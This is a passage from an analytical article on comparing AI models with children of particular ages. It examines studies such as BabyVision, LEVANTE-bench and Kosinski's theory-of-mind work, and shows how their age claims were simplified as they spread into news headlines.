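| 15-year-olds | 46% | 69% | 58% |
| 18-year-olds | 57% | 82% | 62% |
| University students | 70% | 93% | 74% |
| ChatGPT 5 | 90% | 100% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 88% | 100% | 67% |
| Grok 4 | 79% | 100% | 42% |
| DeepSeek | 66% | 100% | 25% |

Demetriou and colleagues argue that models and people share the same basic way of thinking. Both search for information, align it, find relations, form abstractions and monitor the result. Their evidence is that the models' scores fell as the level of the tasks rose, as people's do. They also think a developmental theory is useful to engineers because it shows which abilities a model lacks and in what order to build them. In their view, models operate at the levels people reach in later childhood and adolescence, without the grounding in perception and action that children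 acquire first. They call this "savant-like intelligence". *Profiles of Mind* (2026), a later comparison of models from the same four families, again reports a highly similar structure in people and models, with weak results on visual and spatial tasks.

The argument about levels is weaker than it looks, because scores fall on any test whose questions get harder, whether or not the harder questions belong to a later stage. And if a model can have the abilities of later levels without those of earlier ones, we can't infer the earlier abilities from its level, and that inference is much of what makes a child's stage informative. The practical argument is better, because a test that covers many domains does show where a model is weak. In this study, most of the models were weak on space. But an engineer would learn this from the separate scores, without converting them to ages.

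Converting the results into a single number also caused a problem here. Demetriou and colleagues give IQ-like scores of 119 for ChatGPT, 113 for Gemini, 88 for Grok, 87 for DeepSeek and 112 for the university students, even though Grok outscored the students on the test itself, by 79% to 70%. The four models' scores average about 100, as we would expect if the researchers had standardised them against other models, and they did create 300 simulated cases to represent the four. If so, the models' scores and the students' are on different scales.

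ChatGPT's score on a separate set of puzzles depended heavily on the file format. Each puzzle shows a partly filled four-by-four grid, in which every row and column must contain one square, one triangle, one circle and one cross. The solver must work out which shape belongs in a marked cell. When the researchers uploaded the puzzles as a PDF, ChatGPT solved 25% of the easiest ones, compared with 46% for five-year-olds and 87% for eight-year-olds. When they used screenshots of the same puzzles, it solved all of them. ChatGPT therefore did worse than the five-year-olds with the PDF and better than the eight-year-olds with the screenshots, so testers need to check that a model can see a picture properly before they use its answers to judge its reasoning.

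## BabyVision, which placed models near three-year-olds

ChatGPT could have failed the puzzles in a PDF because of poor sight rather than poor reasoning. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tested sight more directly by giving visual puzzles to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7% right, while adults got 94.1%. On a short version of the test, most of the leading models did worse than the average three-year-old. By July, five models that could also write and run programs scored between 81% and 91%.

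### The puzzles

BabyVision has 388 questions of 22 types, and each question has its own picture. Some ask for the odd one out among nearly identical figures, or for the shadow that matches a figure. Others involve following a line through crossings, solving a maze, counting the blocks in a stack or choosing the next shape in a pattern. Chen and colleagues took the question types from textbooks for children under twelve and from standard tests of visual development. They then searched the web for suitable pictures, and kept a question only if two independent experts agreed on the answer.

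OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. About a third of the questions are multiple choice. If these had four options each, a model that guessed on them and left the rest blank would score about 9%, not far below Claude's score.

### Why the researchers tested children

Babies can tell shapes apart and follow moving objects within months of birth, long before they can talk. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a test of these early skills would measure a model's visual ability with little help from what it had learned from text. Many older picture tests use material for adult experts, and a model can sometimes answer from knowledge alone. In earlier research, one model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, without being given the pictures. Chen and colleagues also wanted to use children's scores to measure how far models were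 behind human development.

The argument about early vision is reasonable, but many of the puzzles are too hard for a baby. The adults, who all had university degrees, scored only 78% on questions about unfolding a cube and 80% on finding identical figures. Chen and colleagues wrote that three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly", and The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* extended the claim to toddlers. Yet Gemini beat the average three-year-old on the short version. If Gemini did about as well there as on the full test, the average three-year-old got more than half of the questions wrong.

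### Twenty children and twenty questions

Chen and colleagues gave the 20-question short version to 20 children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12) and allowed each group one 45-minute class period. All the children came from a single school population, and the researchers warn that children from other populations might do better or worse. Sixteen adults took the full test, but no children did.

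With 20 questions, each one is worth five points. Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds, which is a difference of about four questions. A different choice of questions could have changed this a good deal. If a model can answer half of all such puzzles, its score on 20 randomly chosen ones has a standard deviation of:

√(0.5 × 0.5/20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points

On 388 questions, the same calculation gives 2.5 points. Gemini's 44-point gap to the adults is therefore far too large to be due to luck, but its gap to the six-year-olds is less certain. Chen and colleagues tried to pick representative questions, which helps. The children and models also answered the same 20 questions, so an easy selection would have raised everyone's score. But the effect cancels out only if children and models find the same questions easy.

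The testing conditions differed too. The questions average 26 words, so an adult must have read them to the three-year-olds. Forty-five minutes is a long time for a three-year-old to concentrate, and any who tired would have lowered the children's average and made the models look older. Chen and colleagues ran the models at their highest reasoning setting and averaged several runs.

The sample included no four- or five-year-olds, so Gemini's score could only place it between ages three and six. Most other models scored below the youngest group, so they could be called "under three", but the test could not distinguish a two-year-old's performance from a one-year-old's.

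The age a model is matched to also depends on how hard the puzzles are. *Easy for Children, Hard for AI* describes a similar benchmark, *ChildBench*, which has ten kinds of task, including counting and visual tracking. Five-year-olds got 96% on it, and the best small model got 52% after extra training. A score of about 50% is far below a five-year-old's on ChildBench but above a three-year-old's on BabyVision.

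### Two ways to follow a line

Gemini's 49.7% is an average of very different results. It scored 83.3% on one line-tracing task, Lines Observation, and 13.2% on another, Connect the Lines. The table shows these and some other tasks.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines Observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Connect the Lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
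| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Count 3D Blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Logic Patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |

Judging by the percentages, there seem to have been only nine Lines Observation questions and nineteen Connect the Lines questions, so each figure is rough, but a gap of 70 points is too large to blame on chance. The models' ranking can also reverse on a single task. KimiVL-A3B, the weakest of the main open models with 12.4% overall, got 24.6% on Connect the Lines, nearly twice Gemini's score.

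On a test made up equally of the five kinds of question on which Gemini did best, it would score about 70% and the adults 97%. On a test of its five worst kinds, Gemini would score 24% and the adults 91%. The choice of questions would hardly matter for adults, but it could easily move Gemini from one age group to another. We can't say how much it would matter for six-year-olds, because 20 questions are too few for reliable scores on 22 kinds of task.

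Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn a picture into words before reasoning about it. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described the route of each line in words, lost track at a crossing and mixed up the bins for the cup and the apple core. A person would follow the line by eye or with a finger, without needing to describe it.

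A training experiment gives this explanation some support. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding it for right answers. Its total score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on tracking lines and paths fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers suggest that this kind of training encourages longer reasoning in words, which doesn't help much with following a line. But results from one small model are weak evidence, and Gemini scored 83% on Lines Observation, so models could already do some line tracing.

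The researchers also let models draw their answers on the picture. The best image generator, Google's NanoBanana-Pro, solved 18.3% of 280 adapted puzzles and none of the mazes. Letting models write programs helped much more.

### From January to August

In February, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement listed a new model at 52.3%, just above Gemini at 49.7%. According to a footnote, the new model used a code interpreter, a tool for writing and running programs. Without it, the model scored 43.3%, below Gemini. The next table combines later scores from the Kimi K3 model card on Hugging Face and from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. For simplicity, it calls every code interpreter "Python", after the programming language.

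| Published in 2026 | Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | – |
| February | Qwen3.5-397B | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 81.2% |
| July | GPT-5.5 | – | 83.6% |
| July | Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9% |
| July | Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% |
| August | Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| August | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |

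A child takes three years to go from age three to six, but a plan that assumed in January 2026 that models see like three-year-olds would have been out of date within months. In August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 16 points more than January's best model, even without Python. It also scored about three times as much as January's best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, with roughly a ninth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

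Comparing a model to a child of a certain age also suggests that later models will do better at most things, as older children usually do. Models didn't improve this way. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the science questions of GPQA (91.3% against 87.0%) but slightly lower on BabyVision without Python (12.6% against 14.2%). Later, two Qwen models of the same size differed greatly on BabyVision but only a little on other visual tests, as these results without Python show.

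| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 28.9% | 65.7% | 36.8 |
| Scientific charts (CharXiv) | 78.4% | 83.7% | 5.3 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVision) | 85.1% | 90.0% | 4.9 |
| Physical situations (ERQA) | 62.5% | 65.5% | 3.0 |
| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 84.1% | 85.9% | 1.8 |

Some of these tests left less room for improvement, but ERQA left plenty. One possible explanation is that Qwen trained the newer model on puzzles like BabyVision's, which have been public since January. But Alibaba Cloud said that Qwen3.5's training aimed at hard and varied tasks rather than particular benchmarks. The experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that a little practice would not produce such a large gain, since training on 1,400 puzzles added less than five points. Whatever the cause, the large gain on BabyVision did not come with the similar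 gains in the rest of the model's vision that we would expect in a growing child.

Without Python, Qwen3.8-27B scored 22 points more than Qwen3.5, though it is much smaller and has the same architectural foundation. Better training probably accounts for much of that gain, whereas Chen and colleagues had thought progress might require new designs that preserve the picture throughout the reasoning.

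### What Python changes

A model with Python can write a program that enlarges part of a picture, compares two figures pixel by pixel or follows a line of one colour. This turns some of the puzzles into programming problems. The model still has to understand the question and decide what to compute, but it no longer has to see every detail itself.

Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B are only one point apart without Python but 15 points apart with it, so most of the 15-point difference must come from how well each model uses the tool. Python added about 6 points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 9 for Qwen3.5 and 20 for Qwen3.8-27B. Because the gains vary this much, we can't work out Claude Fable 5's visual ability by subtracting a fixed amount from its 90.5%.

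The benefit also varies between tests. On the Kimi K3 card, Python raises the model's score only from 81.6% to 83.4% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, but from 23% to 41% on ZeroBench, a set of very difficult visual questions. Moonshot gives results with and without Python for these tests but only with Python for BabyVision, so the July scores can't be compared directly with the January ones.

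There is a good argument for allowing tools. People use them too, and Chen and colleagues note that we often solve a maze by drawing or pointing. Someone who wants a model to read a metro map needs the right answer, whether or not the model used a program to find it. Testing a model without the Python it normally has would underestimate what it can do at work.

But BabyVision's age comparison was about how well a model sees, and this argument is about what a model can get done. A finger helps six-year-olds keep track of a line they can already see. With Python, a model can measure things it can't see at all, and Python would be useless to nearly every six-year-old. A comparison with children should use the scores without Python, or at least report the scores both with and without it.

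Giving a model Python can change the age it appears to match. Suppose six-year-olds would get about 70% on the full test, 20 points more than Gemini. Without Python, Qwen3.8-27B would then score a little below a six-year-old, and with Python it would score well above one. The 70% is a guess, because the six-year-olds answered only 20 of the 388 questions.

### Why the models aren't adults either

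By July, someone could have replaced "three-year-old" with "adult", since Claude Fable 5 was within four points of the adults' average, a gap of about 14 of the 388 questions. The comparison with adults has a better basis than the one with children, because the adults took the full test. But Chen and colleagues didn't give the adults Python, and sixteen graduates don't represent adults in general.

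Kimi K3's score of 85.7% can't be matched to a teenager's, even though it is below the adult average. The oldest children tested were twelve and took only the short version, so nobody knows what a twelve-year-old or a fifteen-year-old would score on all 388 questions.

Newer models have come out since August and may well score higher. But even a model that matched the adults' 94.1% without Python would only show that it is as good as these graduates at these puzzles. People with normal adult vision can also do things the puzzles don't test, such as catch a ball or notice that a friend looks tired.

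### What the test got right

BabyVision found a serious weakness that knowledge tests had largely missed. Alibaba Cloud's February table lists scores on both MMMU and BabyVision for three of the January models.

| Model | MMMU | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.7% | 14.2% |

The three models' scores are 35 points apart on BabyVision but within seven points of each other on MMMU, and even the best model got half the BabyVision questions wrong. A buyer going by the MMMU scores might reasonably have expected all three to read a simple diagram well. Their weakness on BabyVision could matter to anyone who uses a model to trace a wire in a circuit diagram or count boxes in a photograph.

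Chen and colleagues chose puzzles from material for children to avoid questions that a model could answer from specialist knowledge. They didn't need to assign models an age to get this benefit. The separate scores for 22 kinds of puzzle gave developers far more information about what to fix than an age did, and adults' results on the same 388 questions showed how much room models had to improve.

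## LEVANTE-bench, which compares models with 1,547 children question by question

BabyVision's ages came from groups of twenty children who answered twenty questions each. In June 2026, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues published *LEVANTE-bench*, a far larger comparison that used 309,108 answers from 1,547 children, or about 200 per child. With that many answers, they could compare total scores and also check whether the same questions are hard for children and models, and whether both choose the same wrong answers. In their subtitle they ask whether a vision-language model is "smarter than a 5th grader", but they don't assign any model an age or a grade.

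### The children and the tasks

The 1,547 children were 5 to 12 years old, and 1,020 of them lived in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. They took six multiple-choice tasks from LEVANTE, a research network that develops free tests of children's learning. In the network's first trials, scores on its tasks rose with age and agreed with other measures in the ways psychologists would expect.

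| Task | What the child or model has to do | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Recognise and compare numbers, do arithmetic and fractions | 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Complete a three-by-three pattern of pictures | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Answer questions about the beliefs and feelings of people in a story | 2–4 |
| Mental rotation | Tell a rotated shape from its mirror image | 2 |
| Sentence understanding | Match a sentence to a picture | 4 |
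| Vocabulary | Match a word to a picture | 4 |

Tan and colleagues gave the same questions and pictures to 19 open models and three commercial ones: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every question at least ten times in English, with the options in a different order each time, so that a habit of choosing "A" would not be mistaken for knowledge.

This design avoids several problems of earlier studies. Kosinski compared models with children who had taken a different version of the test, and no children took the browser test in ChildAgentEval. In LEVANTE-bench, models and children answered the same questions, and mostly the same children took all six tasks, so a gap between two tasks doesn't just reflect different samples of children.

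Even these data would be a poor basis for converting scores to ages. The Colombian children took the tests at school, the Canadian children in a laboratory and the German children at home, so LEVANTE warns against comparing scores between countries. An "average eight-year-old" would mix the three groups in proportions that depend on how many children each team happened to recruit. Many models also got lower vocabulary scores in German or Spanish than in English, so the same model could be assigned a different age in each language.

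### One ability and one order of difficulty

After an initial period, LEVANTE's software began choosing questions to suit each child. A six-year-old and a twelve-year-old might then both get 60% right, but on very different questions. To put children on one scale, researchers use the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the child's ability, θ, minus the question's difficulty, δ: P = e^(θ−δ)/(1 + e^(θ−δ)). LEVANTE's version adds a minimum to account for guessing. With four options, the chance never falls below 25%, and a child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly instead of 50%. For mental rotation, questions can also differ in how sharply they separate weaker children from stronger ones.

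Suppose a test has only two kinds of question, addition with a difficulty of −1 and fractions with a difficulty of 1. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores guessing.

| Age | Average ability | Addition | Fractions | Total, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | 50% | 12% | 31% |
| 8 | 0 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 12 | 2 | 95% | 73% | 84% |

In the Rasch model, if one question is easier than another for one person, it is easier for everyone. Addition is easier than fractions at every age in the table, and children differ only in how far up the scale they are. A child's total score therefore contains all the test's information about ability, regardless of which questions the child got right.

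Suppose a model gets 50% on addition and 73% on fractions. Its addition score matches a six-year-old's and its fractions score matches a twelve-year-old's. Its total of 62% falls between the totals of eight- and ten-year-olds, at about nine, but no nine-year-old in the table does better on fractions than on addition. The age also depends on the mix of questions. The model would come out between seven and eight if three quarters of the questions were addition, and between ten and eleven if three quarters were fractions. An average nine-year-old would come out as nine with all three mixes.

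This can happen even if the order doesn't completely reverse. A model that gets 73% on both kinds of question matches an eight-year-old in addition and a twelve-year-old in fractions. We can give a model a single age only if its scores on every kind of question rise and fall together as children's do, and LEVANTE-bench has the data to check this.

### Which tasks and questions are hard

Tan and colleagues first compared the models with the children across the six tasks. They used the Rasch model to estimate how children would do on all the questions, including those they had not seen, and checked whether each AI model did best on the tasks that children did best on. Larger and more accurate models agreed more with the children. The researchers also repeatedly split the children into two random groups and measured how well the groups agreed with each other. Even the commercial models agreed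 with the children significantly less than the two groups agreed with each other. The gap seemed to come mainly from vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where they did very badly. A correlation across only six tasks is rough, since one unusual task can change it a good deal.

In mental rotation, all the models scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in the analysis right, including the fraction questions given only to older children. Their mathematics scores would put them above the top of the children's scale, but their mental rotation scores are too low to match to any particular age. This weakness may be temporary. GPT-5.5 was already out when the study appeared, and newer models have made large gains on BabyVision's puzzles. Tan and colleagues also note that networks built specially for vision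 can solve mental rotation. If general models learn to do it too, their pattern of scores will change in a way that has little to do with getting older.

The second comparison was whether, within each task, models failed most often on the questions that children failed most often. The correlations were mostly positive but small, and slightly higher for larger models. Two models had to be left out of the mathematics comparison because they answered every question correctly, which left no order of difficulty to compare with the children's.

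Tan and colleagues then compared kinds of question, measuring each score against the same group's or model's average for the whole task. Relative to models, children were better at addition and at finding a missing number, and much worse at multiplication and fractions. The hardest mathematics questions for the models involved counting objects in a picture, which is among the first things children learn to do with numbers. In theory of mind, children's scores differed between questions about reality, emotions and false beliefs, while the models did about equally well on all three. In mental rotation, flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children and harder for models, but this is weak evidence because all the models were close to guessing. In sentence understanding, the same kinds of sentence tended to be hard for both children and models, which supports the comparison.

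School grades show a similar mismatch. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) generated problems for 44 skills from the American mathematics curriculum, from kindergarten to eighth grade. The language models they tested averaged 70% on fourth-grade problems, 59% on fifth-grade problems and 78% on sixth-grade problems. Mixtral 8x7B scored 52% on the fifth-grade problems and 80% on the sixth-grade ones. The 44 skills cover only about a fifth of the curriculum and no children took the test, so the selected sixth-grade skills may simply be easy. Even so, anyone who called Mixtral a sixth grader would have to explain why it failed nearly half of the fifth-grade problems.

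The wording of a prompt can also change a model's score a great deal. Tan and colleagues tried many prompts before the main study, and the smallest Qwen model's scores ranged from 28% to 57% in mathematics and from 48% to 84% in vocabulary. A prompt that told the model to act as an expert raised one InternVL model's matrix reasoning score by about 13 points and lowered a smaller InternVL model's score by about 20. The researchers chose one plain prompt for all models, which makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't establish which score to use when matching a model to a child.

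### Who makes the same mistakes

The third comparison gives the best evidence for likening models to children. Two people who both get 40% right on a question may have chosen quite different wrong answers, and these often reveal how they were thinking. For each question, Tan and colleagues compared the answers that a model gave over its ten or more attempts with the answers of children at each level of ability. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

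D = Σ d × ln(d/m)

Here d is the share of children who chose an option, m is the share of attempts in which the model chose it, and Σ means adding up the results for all options. If the shares are identical, D is zero.

In this invented example, the first option is the right answer.

| | Right | Wrong 1 | Wrong 2 | Wrong 3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | – |
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
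| Model B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.42 |

Models A and B have the same score, but only A falls for the same wrong answer as the children.

In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models answered most like lower-ability children, who were often younger, and larger models answered more like higher-ability children. This pattern parallels children's development, and a total score could not have shown it. A teacher who knows which mistakes young children make might be able to predict some of a small model's mistakes on these tasks.

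Part of the parallel may come from accuracy alone. Able children and accurate models both usually choose the right answer, so their answers will be similar however they arrive at them. The formula strengthens this effect by heavily penalising a model for never choosing an option that some children choose. A model that answered the example question correctly all ten times would have a divergence of about 15, given the tiny number the researchers add to avoid dividing by zero. On any one question, such a model will nearly always be closest to the group with the most right answers.

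Accuracy probably doesn't explain everything, though, because we would then expect the same pattern in vocabulary and matrix reasoning, and it mostly didn't appear. There, the match depended on the model and was often about equally good for children of low and high ability. Divergence in mental rotation was low for everyone, perhaps because the models hardly differed from each other.

The vocabulary result disagrees with an earlier study by some of the same researchers. *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gave models a picture vocabulary task that 1,780 children and adults had taken, and found that weaker models answered more like younger children, and stronger models more like older children and adults. The two studies used different kinds of model and slightly different measures, and either difference may explain the disagreement. For now, we can't assume that a model that resembles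 younger children on one vocabulary test will also resemble them on another.

### Comparing training with growing up

A small model doesn't grow into a large one the way a five-year-old grows into a twelve-year-old. Training a single model is a closer equivalent to growing up. Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training, and researchers can test these like children of different ages. Tan and colleagues couldn't do this in LEVANTE-bench because they knew of no prominent family of vision-language models with published checkpoints.

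*Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models* (Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma, 2024) tested 1,232 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of eight language models, on numbers, grammar, concepts and abstract reasoning. All four abilities improved mainly between about 100 million and 20 billion tokens of training. Grammar improved between 250 million and 7 billion tokens, and abstract reasoning between 1 and 20 billion. This loosely resembles the order in children, who acquire much of their language before school and improve at abstract reasoning until late adolescence. The researchers call the match weak, and the ranges for grammar and abstract reasoning overlap a good deal. All the checkpoints also came from one family, whose models read the same text in the same order, and Shah and Varma later warned that the order of the text could produce such a sequence.

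The DevBench study also followed one vision-language model, OpenCLIP, through 32 training checkpoints. On the vocabulary task, early checkpoints were most like younger children and late ones most like older people, as a developmental comparison would predict. On other tasks, the similarity between the model's word associations and people's hardly changed, and its judgements of which objects are alike became less similar to adults'. On a task about how infants aged 4 to 14 months group pictures, an untrained copy of the model with random settings matched the infants far better than the fully trained one did (0.25 against 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). Since an untrained network is not at an infant's stage of development, a closer match on one task can arise for other reasons.

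Other evidence also suggests a parallel. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the language features researchers can find inside checkpoints progress from childlike ones to ones that otherwise appear only in the adult brain. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) found that as the open model Olmo2 trained, it generally learned to report the facts of a false-belief story, such as where an object was and who had moved it, before it could predict what a mistaken character would do. A child also has to follow Maxi's story before working out where he will look for his chocolate.

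In the same study, the largest Olmo2 model acquired two abilities in the same order as children, but the earlier one was still unreliable when the later one appeared. When a passage used the word "thinks", the model was more likely to treat a character as mistaken, even one who had watched the object being moved. Late in training, its scores on some of these easy passages suddenly fell as its scores on harder ones rose. It also made mistakes about the character who had moved the object and so had to know where it was. Its answers about this character changed with what the other character knew.

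### Why training can't be converted into years

Even if the order were the same, assigning an age to a checkpoint would require a rule for converting training into years. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* that no such rule is generally accepted, but they illustrate a simple one based on waking hours. They trained models to connect words with images, using 2,441 hours of video from cameras worn by 48 young children. If a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, the video amounts to about seven months of experience.

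The best model then chose the right picture out of four 82% of the time for common objects. It had as many hours of experience as a seven-month-old baby, but its score would put it above age one, since one-year-olds recognise few of these words. During their second year, however, children learn the words much faster than the models did when given more data. The comparison also favours the model, because its visual system had already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. Models whose visual systems had trained only on the children's videos did much worse. The best model got only 48% on LEVANTE's harder vocabulary task, partly because many of the words never came up in the videos.

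Children's learning speeds up in a way that the training of language models does not. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a Rasch model to parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In a simplified form, his equation for a child's ability at age t is:

θ = constant + κ × ln(t)

The odds of saying a word then grow in proportion to t^κ. If κ is 1, a child who has heard 10% more speech has 10% better odds of saying any given word. With a κ of 10.6, the same 10% multiplies the odds by about 2.7 (1.1^10.6). Frank's estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. He also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and their κ values clustered around 1.

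Frank's figures for children rely on parents' reports and on how well the equation fits, and he doesn't claim to have shown what causes the acceleration. Possible causes include improvements in children's memory and attention, and their ability to use words they know to work out new ones. But if the difference is even roughly this large, a model that has seen twice as much text has not changed in the way a child does between ages one and two.

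### What scientists learn without an age

Researchers can also learn about children from models without knowing what age of child a model matches. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) describes how. The researcher first adapts a task so that it makes the same demands on people and models, then states which measurement of the model stands for which measurement of people. For example, words to which the model assigns a low probability should take people longer to read. The researcher then compares the results, especially where rival theories predict different ones, and repeats the comparison with models that differ in one respect. This last step matters most for studying development, because two learning curves can look alike for unrelated reasons. Shah and colleagues therefore want experiments that change the training and check whether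 the curve changes as the theory predicts.

Researchers can control all the text a language model is trained on, but they can't control everything a child hears for years. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) describes an experiment on an unusual English pattern in which "a" goes with a plural, as in "a beautiful five days". Researchers removed every example of the pattern from a model's training text but left related phrases such as "a few days". The model still handled new examples much better than chance, whereas models trained on scrambled versions of the pattern did not. A learner can therefore pick up this rare pattern from more common related phrases, without hearing it or being born knowing it. This doesn't prove that children learn it that way, but it removes one reason for thinking they couldn't.

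Frank and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the children's videos. When someone spoke, the words referred to something visible on camera only about 10% of the time. When the researchers trained their best model on that tenth alone, its score rose from 82% to 89%. When they removed that tenth instead, the score fell sharply, while removing an equally large set of other moments slightly improved it. This suggests that babies may learn their first nouns mostly from a small share of what they hear. It also fits earlier findings that children learn words faster when their parents talk more about things that parent and child can both see.

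## How age comparisons spread from papers to headlines

Tan and colleagues mentioned a fifth grader in the subtitle of their study but gave no model an age. Other researchers have put an age in the abstract, where even people who skim the paper will see it. University publicists, journalists and other researchers then repeated the age, often without the details readers need to judge it.

### Nine, seven, three

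In the abstract of his February 2023 paper, Kosinski compared davinci-003 with nine-year-olds. He also gave the model's score there, but didn't name the study that supplied the children's results until later in the paper. He later renamed the paper *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, and it had gone through seven versions by November 2024. In August 2023, he compared the model with three-year-olds, the lowest age he used for it, in *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023).

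| Version | davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 93%, nine-year-olds | – |
| March 2023 | 90%, seven-year-olds | 95%, better than seven-year-olds |
| August 2023 | 35%, three-year-olds | 90%, seven-year-olds |
| February 2024 | 20%, no age in the abstract | 75%, six-year-olds |

The age assigned to davinci-003 fell by six years in about six months because Kosinski switched to a different group of children and then made the test stricter. Both changes were improvements. In the change log of *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, he wrote that performance had dropped "but the results and the conclusions remain the same". That is fair if the conclusion is that newer models do better than older ones, but the ages most people had heard about did change.

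The early news reports used the highest age. Discover Magazine's *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* (2023) placed the model at the level of "a nine year old human" in its subheading. The article included Kosinski's warning that the model might have solved the stories without theory of mind, but left out the scores, the number of stories and the study of children. IFLScience did include the 93% score.

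TechRadar's headline said that ChatGPT "is only 2 months old" but "has a brain of a 9-year ...", which turns a result on one kind of story into a description of a whole mind. The article gives the score as 94%, or 17 of 20, but 17 of 20 is 85%, the model's score on the stories about mislabelled containers. The model also solved all twenty stories about moved objects, for a total of 37 out of 40, or 93%. The article does pass on Kosinski's advice to treat the results with caution, and its writer found it hard to believe that a chatbot could be anywhere near as intelligent as a child.

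Later that spring, Discover Magazine reported that GPT-3.5 was on a par with a seven-year-old, without mentioning that it had put the model's age at nine in February. The new article was more careful, describing Ullman's altered stories and another test of more than 1,300 questions about characters' mental states, on which GPT-4 got only 60% right. In *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, published by Stanford's business school, where Kosinski works, Gilson (2023) wrote that GPT-4 had reached nearly 90% on the container stories, as one might expect from a seven-year-old. In the March version, Kosinski had given that age to GPT-3.5 and placed GPT-4 above it.

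After the study came out in a journal, the psychology news site PsyPost covered it in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (Dolan, 2025). The first paragraph gave GPT-4's new score and its new age equivalent, six years. The article also explained that a model had to answer every question about a task correctly to get credit. But it compared the models that solved 20% of the tasks with three-year-olds, although the abstract of *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* gives no age for those models. In August 2023, Kosinski had matched three-year-olds to a score of 35%, which fits the curve that Wellman and colleagues drew from children's results. On that curve, a score of 20% corresponds to a child of about two years and five months.

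Other retellings mix figures from different versions of Kosinski's paper. *Making sense of transformer success*, a scholarly article from April 2025, still compares GPT-3.5 to three-year-olds and GPT-4 to seven-year-olds, as the August 2023 version did. It also links those ages to model sizes of 175 billion and over a trillion parameters, although Kosinski had listed GPT-4's size as unknown. *LLMs Can Get Inside Your Head*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-4 outperformed seven-year-olds by solving 90% of one type of task and 60% of the other. Those scores average 75%, which Kosinski matched to six-year-olds. A summary on the Longterm Wiki combines GPT-4's 95% score from the March version with the comparison to nine-year-olds from the February version, which was written before GPT-4 came out.

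Kosinski himself gave nearly all of these ages at some point. A reader who sees "seven-year-old" can't tell which version it came from. He used that age for a score of 90% in both March and August, but for different models on tests of very different difficulty. In July 2026, Stanford's page for Kosinski's working paper still showed the ages from March 2023. That month, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds, which matches the published study.

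### From a pilot study to toddlers

Chen and colleagues put their age comparison on the first page of the BabyVision paper. In the abstract, they wrote that Gemini, at 49.7%, lagged behind six-year-olds. But that is its score on all 388 questions, and the six-year-olds answered only twenty. A chart below the abstract compares models with people of different ages, and its caption doesn't mention the twenty-question version either. The researchers call the work with children a "pilot study" in the introduction. Several pages later, they describe the twenty questions and the groups of twenty children, and add in a footnote that all the children came from one school population.

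The Decoder reported the study under the headline "Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily". This table shows which of the study's details The Decoder kept.

| | Ages | Number of children | 20-question version | Single school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
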